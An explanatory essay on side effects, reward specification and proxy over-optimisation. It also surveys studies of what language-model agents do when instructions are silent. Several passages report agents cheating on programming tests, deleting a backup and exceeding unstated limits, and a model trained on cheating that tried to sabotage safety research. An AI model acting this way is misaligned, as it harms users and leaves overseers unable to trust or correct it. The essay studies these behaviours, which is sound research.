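Researchers can test whether an agent damages things that its score doesn't measure, although they can't safely test what an AI would do with absolute power. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. An agent moves around a large grid and earns reward for a task, such as removing red cells or building patterns on blue squares. The grid also contains patterns that the reward doesn't cover. Damage to them is a side effect, a change that the objective neither rewarded nor penalised.

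The Game of Life suits this question because small disturbances can spread. In the standard rules, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Four live cells in a square block therefore never change. If one dies, the block re-forms at the next step. But if one extra live cell appears directly beside the block, two of the original cells die of overcrowding, and after four steps nothing is left. The number of cells an agent touches is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent in SafeLife can disturb patterns merely by approaching them.

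A designer could list every pattern that the agent must not damage, but that would mean specifying everything again. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tests a method that avoids the list, called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets an additional goal, unrelated to its task, and loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve that goal:

score for an action = task reward − λ × |what it could achieve after the action − what it could achieve after doing nothing|

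λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut through a pattern saves the agent one point on its task. If it did nothing, it could earn 40 points on the additional goal, but after trampling the pattern it could earn only 25. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for this 15-point drop is 1.5 points, which is more than the shortcut saves, so the agent does better to go round. The penalty also applies to gains, so an agent that seized enough resources to earn 90 points on the additional goal would lose five points. This gives it a reason not to gather power.

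Earlier tests of the method used small preset worlds, each with one possible side effect that happened immediately. SafeLife's levels are randomly generated, and they give the agent many opportunities to cause damage, with consequences that unfold over time. The 2020 study found that an agent with one additional goal could complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects. This is encouraging because nobody had told the agent which patterns mattered.

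The method may work less well in human surroundings because it protects what the agent can do rather than what people value. A cleaning robot that shredded a family's only photographs of a grandmother might lose almost none of its ability to achieve its additional goal. The method could also treat useful changes as damage. If the robot were asked to clear a blocked doorway, the method would penalise it for opening up the room.

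*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) later experimented with removing red cells and building new patterns, both in still levels and in levels where the patterns also change by themselves. Any difference from the start of a still level must be the agent's doing, but in a changing level the agent has to learn which differences it caused and which would have happened anyway. This is even harder outside a simulation, because nobody can rerun the same events without the agent.

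All of these agents learned in small artificial worlds, and the researchers decided which patterns would count as damage. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to leave its surroundings alone, which would help with unspecified attributes that are already in good condition. They provide no evidence that an agent would learn on its own what people want.

### A jigsaw on the dining table

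*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, also from 2019, proposes inferring what people care about from how they have already arranged things. A robot might arrive in a house and find a half-finished jigsaw on the dining table and the family eating dinner on the sofa. Nobody has mentioned the jigsaw, but if the family didn't care about it, they would probably have cleared it away.

Suppose a jigsaw has a 90% chance of surviving a week of family meals if the family cares about it and a 5% chance if they don't. If a robot initially thinks both equally likely and then finds the jigsaw intact, it should be about 95% confident that the family cares. Attainable utility preservation would discourage the robot from changing the jigsaw or the crumbs beside it, for much the same reasons. A robot that infers what people care about from the state of the house can distinguish the two, because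 the crumbs took no effort to preserve.

The robot needs a reasonable idea of what people can do and how much money or effort it takes. A damp patch may have remained on the ceiling for ten years because repairs are expensive, and a robot that ignored the expense might conclude that the family wanted it there. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same problem in inferring what people want from their behaviour, and here the state of the house is the evidence of that behaviour.

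The method also works only for things that people have had a chance to protect or change. In 1900, a robot could not have learned that people depended on the ozone layer by looking at what they had built or arranged.

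## How much must be specified, and how strongly a proxy can safely be optimised

A system can't infer everything people want from how they have arranged the world, so its designers have to supply some of the information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an objective can require an enormous amount of information before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Their proof covers objectives that are based on outcomes and that designers fix in advance.

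Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards having fewer outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and pass the tests by changing the simulator. The company could forbid both once it had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many other possible failures to rule out one by one.

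### Two kinds of ignorance

Their theorem uses two baselines, both measured by the true reward, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how good an outcome is.

The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average result an uninformed policy can achieve, where "uninformed" means chosen without information about the world or what people want. In the grid example, V₀ is roughly the value of running the grid as people do now, because an agent acting at random would change very little.

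The primordial value, V̄, is the best average result from maximising an uninformed reward, one that contains no information about what people want. Here the agent knows the world thoroughly but has an arbitrary goal, like the robot whose goal is a random function of its camera images. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between V̄ and V₀. If the threshold is close to V₀, a "catastrophe" may be only slightly worse than leaving things alone.

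The theorem also depends on attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might turn out to be in. Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if its maximiser is to reach the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

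Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline, b, is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an uninformed reward. Any dataset or written description that designers use to build the proxy must be at least about this long.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.001 and attainability is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then about 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel in plain text.

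A simple case shows where the 4 million comes from. Suppose one in a thousand outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are dealt at random into a million piles, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose whichever outcome in that pile has the highest proxy score. For the agent to choose a safe outcome half the time, a safe outcome must score highest in about half the piles. By chance, a safe outcome would score highest in only one pile in a thousand. Raising that to half takes about four bits per pile, or about 4 million bits in total.

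If people supplied the information by choosing between fixed pairs of outcomes, they would have to make at least 4 million choices, because each choice would provide at most one bit. This would be expensive but possible.

### Half a megabyte or a million terabytes

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for their coding agent. They treat an outcome as the complete record of what the agent will observe, including requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that designers would need to specify millions or billions of them because any single record is unlikely to be attainable. A million terabytes is two trillion times half a megabyte.

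The formula shows which inputs could produce such a difference. The threshold is 0.5 throughout this table.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Least information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | One in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.001 | One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 10 to the power of −4.8 trillion | One in a million | 1 million terabytes |

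Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the amount of information that must be specified by a thousand. That amount depends on the baseline term only through its logarithm, so the term has to be extremely small before the amount reaches a million terabytes.

The terabyte figure for the coding agent is an informal guess at the length of a record, whereas the theorem concerns the information needed to identify a safe one. The two can differ greatly. A film takes up gigabytes, but if one film in eight is suitable for children, identifying a suitable one takes only three bits of information about what is suitable. The figure therefore holds only if acceptable records are nearly as rare as any particular record, which Marklund and colleagues don't show.

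For comparison, the 550 billion tokens on which Tice and colleagues trained each of their models come to about two terabytes, at four bytes per token. Only part of that text is about what people want, but it still seems easily enough to supply half a megabyte of relevant information, though not a million terabytes. The theorem gives only a minimum, however, so a proxy could contain far more than half a megabyte of relevant information and still lead to disaster.

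### Blackouts on Tuesday and Wednesday

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. This is a very strong assumption, because trained networks work largely by treating similar cases similarly. It rules out the main way a modest amount of information could cover many outcomes.

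Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a group, meaning the agent's best chance of ending up in it.

This helps less when the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one outcome is attainable, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about six bits. If the outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is still one in a million, and the minimum stays at 4 million bits.

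Marklund and colleagues make the all-or-none assumption for a world without randomness, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. This assumption fits the grid poorly. The group "no blackout this year" contains a vast number of possible records, which differ in details such as the exact second each sensor reports. An agent could hardly ever bring about one particular record, but a competent operator can prevent a blackout in almost any year.

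The all-or-none assumption is more plausible when a whole kind of outcome depends on one unknown fact, such as whether a disease is curable. The argument is therefore strongest for systems so capable that designers can't foresee even the broad kinds of outcome they could produce. But Theorem 2 still allows no generalisation between groups, so if a principle such as "don't kill people" applies to a huge number of groups, its application to each one counts as a separate piece of information.

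### Some optimisation but not too much

Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation of a very imperfect proxy can do better than an uninformed policy, and call this Goldilocks' Law.

Researchers can limit optimisation by penalising the agent for moving away from a starting policy, with distance measured by KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent is to take an action than the starting policy was, averaged over the actions the agent takes. An agent that always does something the starting policy did once in a million times has a divergence of about 20 bits using base-2 logarithms, or 13.8 nats using natural logarithms, which researchers mostly use.

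With this penalty, the probability of each policy is proportional to its starting probability × e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose the grid agent is at first almost equally likely to choose poor or good maintenance, and has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the safety shutdowns. The true rewards of these three policies are 0.4, 0.6 and −1 respectively, but their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 3.

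| Optimisation pressure, λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.21 |
| 7 | −0.53 |
| 10 | −1.00 |

At first, more pressure mostly replaces poor maintenance with good maintenance. Later it mostly makes disabling the shutdowns more likely, because a much higher score eventually outweighs even a one-in-a-million starting probability. The average falls from 0.53 to −0.53 as pressure rises from 5 to 7, so designers who waited for results to worsen would have little warning.

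Theorem 3, the formal version of Goldilocks' Law, guarantees less than this table might suggest. It assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and some chance that these policies differ in true reward. Under these assumptions, for any positive limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive optimisation pressure at which the average true reward exceeds V₀.

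The proof constructs such a proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so the first slight increase in optimisation pressure helps on average. Designers can't tell from the theorem how much pressure is safe, and the improvement could be negligible. The theorem also doesn't apply to every proxy, since optimising one that ran opposite to the true reward would do harm from the start.

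### Proxies that can't mislead

It would be simpler to find a proxy that is safe at any level of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that covers only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. They conclude that designers can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they include.

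This works only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can also choose at random each evening what to clean. One policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of evenings. Another cleans both the attic and the kitchen, on 50% of evenings. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is now hackable, because it scores the first policy higher (0.6 against 0.5) even though the second is worth more to the owner (1.0 against 0.6).

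Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for worlds with finitely many states and actions. If the system can choose any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two ranks them all equally. The same holds when only policies close to the highest proxy score are considered. If the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, though it may not be one that designers would think of. Language models choose their words at random from a distribution, so the result for randomised policies is more relevant to them.

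It is also less alarming than it sounds, because ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, which the robot is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. The practical risk depends on which policies a search reaches and how much true reward people lose as a result, and researchers can measure both.

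### Rising, then falling

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, the networks that supply the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models as proxies.

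They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The true reward, as judged by the large model, rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves closely fit these formulas:

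best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the true reward peaks when d is α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, the true reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

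Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any increase in the score would then be real improvement, so the true reward would keep rising, though more slowly than the score. The proxies must have some other flaw, such as giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long.

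Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used as the measure of true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of how many comparisons people provide. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence in nats, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

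gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

More divergence therefore stops helping beyond a point that depends on the data and rises only with the logarithm of M. To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of people. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. The square root of log M fitted the results very well, accounting for about 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a straight line. Log M itself fitted almost as well, so the very slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. If the gain were simply proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

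These proxies helped even though 300,000 comparisons provide at most 300,000 bits beyond what the proxies had already learned, far fewer than the 4 million in the worked example. That fits Goldilocks' Law, because best-of-n sampling applies limited optimisation pressure. But the two models make different assumptions about ignorance. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an answer chosen without any information is as good as average, so optimising without information at worst wastes effort. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a capable optimiser with an uninformed reward does far worse than an uninformed policy. Aouad and colleagues' assumption seems reasonable for choosing among chatbot answers, most of which are harmless, but less so for an agent that runs an electricity grid.

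### A better judge, a worse teacher

Developers now often use language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on the verdicts of such judges. The judges and the story-writing models came from the Qwen3 family, and the story-writing models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. A separate 32-billion-weight model, trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, rated the resulting stories.

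In one run, the writer's Elo rating, which summarises who wins in paired comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the writer at its best would beat its later self about 85% of the time. The judge in that run had learned to reason before giving its verdict. Judges that reasoned predicted the large model's preferences on a fixed set of human stories better than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced writers with lower peak ratings. Among the saved versions of one judge, the most accurate was also not the best for training writers, since a version that was right 79.2% of the time gave better results than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time.

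Raychev and colleagues suspect that the reasoning became less reliable on stories unlike those the judges were trained on, but they didn't test this. The comparison also depends on the 32-billion-weight model, which answers without reasoning first and may favour the same stories as the judges that do likewise. When a different model compared the best stories from each kind of training, those from training with the non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which training was better.

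In one run with a highly rated writer, where variety was left unspecified, 94% of the stories examined began with the same line. The judge compared stories two at a time, so it did not directly reward variety across the collection. A reader who saw only one story would not have noticed the repetition.

None of these experiments used people to measure true quality during optimisation, and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiments establish that optimising a learned proxy can reduce quality by another learned standard. It is harder to tell how much less people would like the results. The 32-billion-weight model's judgements matched readers' votes on 79% of a set of human stories, but nobody checked whether they also matched people's judgements of stories written after heavy optimisation.

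### Staying close to the base model

The usual safeguard is to penalise KL divergence from a base model, typically the language model before this stage of training. A reward model is trained on answers much like the base model's, so its errors should be smallest on such answers. But Aouad and colleagues' formula shows that a tight limit on divergence also limits the possible improvement, even if the proxy is perfect.

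Evidence that the penalty helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At any given divergence, it didn't improve the true reward, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Raychev and colleagues got their best result, a peak rating of 1,122, with the weakest penalty they tried, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Their strongest penalties were probably too restrictive for that task.

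Training without a link to the base model can still fail badly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested such a method on Pythia models. The 2.8-billion-weight model over-optimised severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. Training with a well-tuned penalty stayed close to the base model. A divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and Gao and colleagues similarly warn against using divergence to compare optimisation methods.

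KL divergence measures how unusual behaviour is, not how harmful it is. A sequence of twenty steps, each of which the base model would take half the time, has a divergence of 20 bits, about the same as a single one-in-a-million action. The sequence could be a harmless holiday plan, while the single action could be sabotage.

Rare behaviour can also add very little to a policy's KL divergence from the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the base model produces an answer whose score is too high by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy could behave identically except that it produces such errors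 once in 100,000 answers. Its average score would rise by at least about 10, but its divergence from the base model would be only 0.00015 nats. Users would get the same answers as before 99.999% of the time, so the true reward would hardly change. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

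Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text that the base model would almost never write. But they expect errors to be related to quality in practice, and they warn that future reward models could have heavy tails. Their negative result shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Designers could also rule out this kind of failure by capping the score.

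Even without huge errors, a proxy can go wrong if it tracks the true reward only while the system behaves normally. Among ordinary restaurants, for example, a long queue is a fair sign of good food. But a manager who earned a bonus for long queues could create them by sacking half the staff, and they would then be a sign of bad service. Laidlaw and colleagues study proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy but can stop doing so under optimisation. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalising changes in a system's actions can be ineffective, and propose penalising changes in how often it ends up in each situation instead. Small changes in action can add up. A driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment acts almost normally but ends up off the road. Kwa and colleagues add that the heavy-tail problem remains even if the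 KL penalty applies to situations.

Designers can also keep correcting the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested. Marklund and colleagues assume in their theorems that the proxy is fixed before the system learns about its surroundings. They suggest that designers could instead give feedback as the system acts, and that the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The grid company would then need to judge only the kinds of change the agent was considering, rather than every outcome it might bring about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

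## What trained models do where their instructions are silent

A score will leave something out however often developers correct it, and users will leave things out of their instructions to the finished system. Researchers have tested what language models do about such gaps by giving them no task, by leaving a requirement or a limit out of a task, and by training them on something narrow to see what else changes.

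### Nothing to do

In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests, including conversations between two copies of it. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, which quotes the card, the copies received only a few open-ended prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations they quickly turned to consciousness and self-awareness. The researcher who set up the conversations recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that practically all of them went on to "spirals of gratitude" and then to something like bliss. A sample in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with the copies exchanging "Namaste" and descriptions of silence.

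An attractor state is one that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The card suggests that the patterns may be preferences that exist apart from contact with users. But the conversation could end the same way even if the model had no preference for that ending. Each copy responds to text from a model with the same tendencies, so a small bias can build up. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after thirty replies. Even if a model's output describes the final state as joyful, that doesn't show that the model steered the conversation there.

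What a model writes about itself also depends on later training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that the later Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them. If he is right, repeating the experiment with that model would partly measure that training.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the conversation partner. He ran six models three times each and told them "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run had ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note to itself for the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't do anything else. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

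| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 designed an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it could not run the program. Gemini predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got it wrong and described the failure as an exciting discovery.

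The instructions partly specified what the agent should do. They described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have disobeyed them. The operator's replies mattered too. One Opus run ended with reflections on how finitude creates meaning, a topic it took up after the operator mentioned being mortal. Szeider's settings also left little randomness in word choice, which makes three similar runs less surprising, though Grok produced all three patterns with the randomness set to zero.

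All 18 runs produced things that people recognise and take an interest in, such as algorithms, experiments and philosophical essays. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation is that the models learned from human text. Companies presumably train on much of the same text, so later training probably also contributes to the contrast between GPT-5 and Opus. The experiment provides little evidence about values, because the agents could help or harm only the operator. None asked for more abilities, which is mildly reassuring, but they had no task for which more would have been useful.

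*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) later found that a model's habits can depend on which model it is talking to. In this experiment the models did have a task, as seven of them debated 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the pair settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. In debates between different models, some influenced their partners much more than others. Claude Haiku tended to draw other models towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

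### Passing the tests

In ordinary use, a model's instructions don't cover every part of its task. Programming is convenient for studying this because automatic tests provide a score, which researchers can compare with what the user asked for.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it examined sometimes cheated, even on the 145 problems with unambiguous wording. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, the more capable ones cheated less.

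These results are compatible. A more capable model can solve more of the problems in *EvilGenie* honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, greater ability can't produce an honest pass, but it may help a model find a dishonest one. *EvilGenie* warns that cheating may have moved to harder problems than it contains.

A program can also pass its tests and disappoint its user without any obvious cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 larger tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program to the core of an operating system. The agents can see tests of individual features, and the benchmark measures the gap between passing those tests and meeting the full specification. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. The specification required the features to work together, but the visible tests did not check this.

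### Limits that nobody mentioned

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial and open-source agent products to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and an old backup with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three deleted the backup. No one had told the agents to keep it, but most people would have checked before deleting it.

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios of this kind and ran them about 7,500 times. In one comparison, they gave the product Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. The rate also depended on the software around the model. It was between 0.2% and 4.5% for a product that asks the user before continuing, and between 5.4% and 27.7% for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged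 from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so these rates don't measure the model's values alone.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It adapted 48 tasks and tested five models in four agent programs. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent finished the task, stayed within its limits, or did both.

| How the instructions treated the limits | Finished | Kept within limits | Both |
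|---|---|---|---|
| Stated them fully | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Left them ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Left them out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents finished their tasks about as often when the limits were left out of their instructions, but every run that finished then broke at least one limit. Part of this drop in compliance may come from the study's design. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by limits they had removed from the instructions, and they also changed the information that came with the agents' tools. In one ambiguous version, for example, they described restricted tools as resources for the task. A new employee would also break many rules that the employer had hidden, particularly if restricted supplies were labelled as available to use. The agents could have asked, but across all the kinds of missing information they did so in only 26.6% of runs with one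 of the programs and about 10% with the others.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 tasks in running computer systems, each with 32 versions of the instruction. Depending on the model and product, agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. (The abstract gives the same range for all runs.) Agents were hardly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect many people. But only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, and the step in which a person approves each action was switched off. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping on 19.51% of harmless requests, in scenarios designed to elicit it.

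*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives a milder picture. The researchers cut 100 real programming sessions short and had another model play the user from there, steering towards a situation where the agent might overstep. Across three models and three situations, about seven in ten of the 900 runs received the lowest score for overstepping on a ten-point scale. The rates differed greatly between situations. Depending on the model, agents used a colleague's login in 1% to 6% of runs, changed files in 6% to 31% when the user had only asked questions, and tried to get round a file lock in 87% to 94%.

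Because an agent could reasonably have mistaken the lock for a fault, Lim and Neo repeated that part with an explicit rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped changing them completely, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13% of runs. The first two models had apparently failed to work out what the user wanted, since they obeyed once told. Their willingness to follow instructions is encouraging, but the user has to think of the rule first.

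### Supplying what the user left out

Models often meet needs that the user did not mention. In one scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user asked for help connecting a colleague's wireless earbuds so that the two of them could listen to a podcast with one earbud each. A model connected the earbuds and then checked the sound settings. It switched from stereo to mono so that both people would hear everything, centred the volume balance, which had favoured the right ear, and started the podcast again. The user had not asked for these adjustments but would have been annoyed without them.

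The best of the 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios, and on average met 72.7% of the requirements in each. If a scenario had four requirements and the model had an independent 72.7% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four only 28% of the time. The actual rate of 48.3% is higher, which suggests that the model tends to meet requirements together, though it could also mean that some scenarios are much easier than others. Neither 48.3% nor 72.7% is a success rate for everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios until a model failed and discarded the ones that every model passed.

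*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) covers cases where the user doesn't know all the requirements either. For example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, so the owner asks for a program that retries each one. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so the program would charge customers twice. An agent that reads the records can avoid this without asking anyone.

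Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover. When the instructions stated all five, eight leading models fully succeeded in 61% to 83% of tasks on the first attempt. When the instructions covered at most two, this fell to between 3% and 28%. The models still met 42% to 69% of the individual requirements, although the incomplete instructions covered only about 14% of them on average. As with the bus plans, how good that is depends on whether one unmet requirement ruins the work, as a double charge might.

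Inference explains only part of the difference between 14% and 42% or more. When Liu and colleagues told the same models to follow the instruction literally, the models still met 26% to 50% of the requirements, presumably because some requirements follow from doing the stated task competently. Looking for unstated requirements added 16 to 34 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues told the models in that condition to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed, so this isn't quite their default behaviour either.

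Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that in 72 the agent mishandled information about what the task required. In 25 of them, it replaced a rule in the project's documents with one it made up. Complaints from a simulated user helped, but after four attempts the models fully succeeded in only 23% to 63% of tasks.

Such gaps are common in real work. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real programming sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements users added later.

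### When narrow training spreads

Training can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Although the examples contained no opinions about people or AI, the trained model produced malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, whereas the original model gave none.

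Training on the same flaws had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for them, for instance to teach a computer security class. Whether the behaviour spread therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. On the persona account, the training had selected a character who would quietly sabotage a user's program.

Several bad traits appeared together in the model, and people also associate these traits with one another. This is good evidence that trained networks group behaviours in ways that are meaningful to humans, and it counts against the view that each unspecified attribute is set independently at random. If training left unspecified behaviour to chance, we would expect a different result, such as incoherence or an arbitrary habit, because there are far more ways to be odd than to be recognisably wicked.

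A model that consistently does the opposite of what people value must represent some of those values, but this doesn't show which bundle of traits training will select. In the version of the bus example where the seven unscored features are always right or wrong together, one mistake makes all seven wrong. Developers who rely on good traits to bring other good traits with them run the risk that bad traits will bring other bad ones.

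In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in more realistic training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable. As it learned to cheat, the model also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of runs, though it had not been rewarded for either. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

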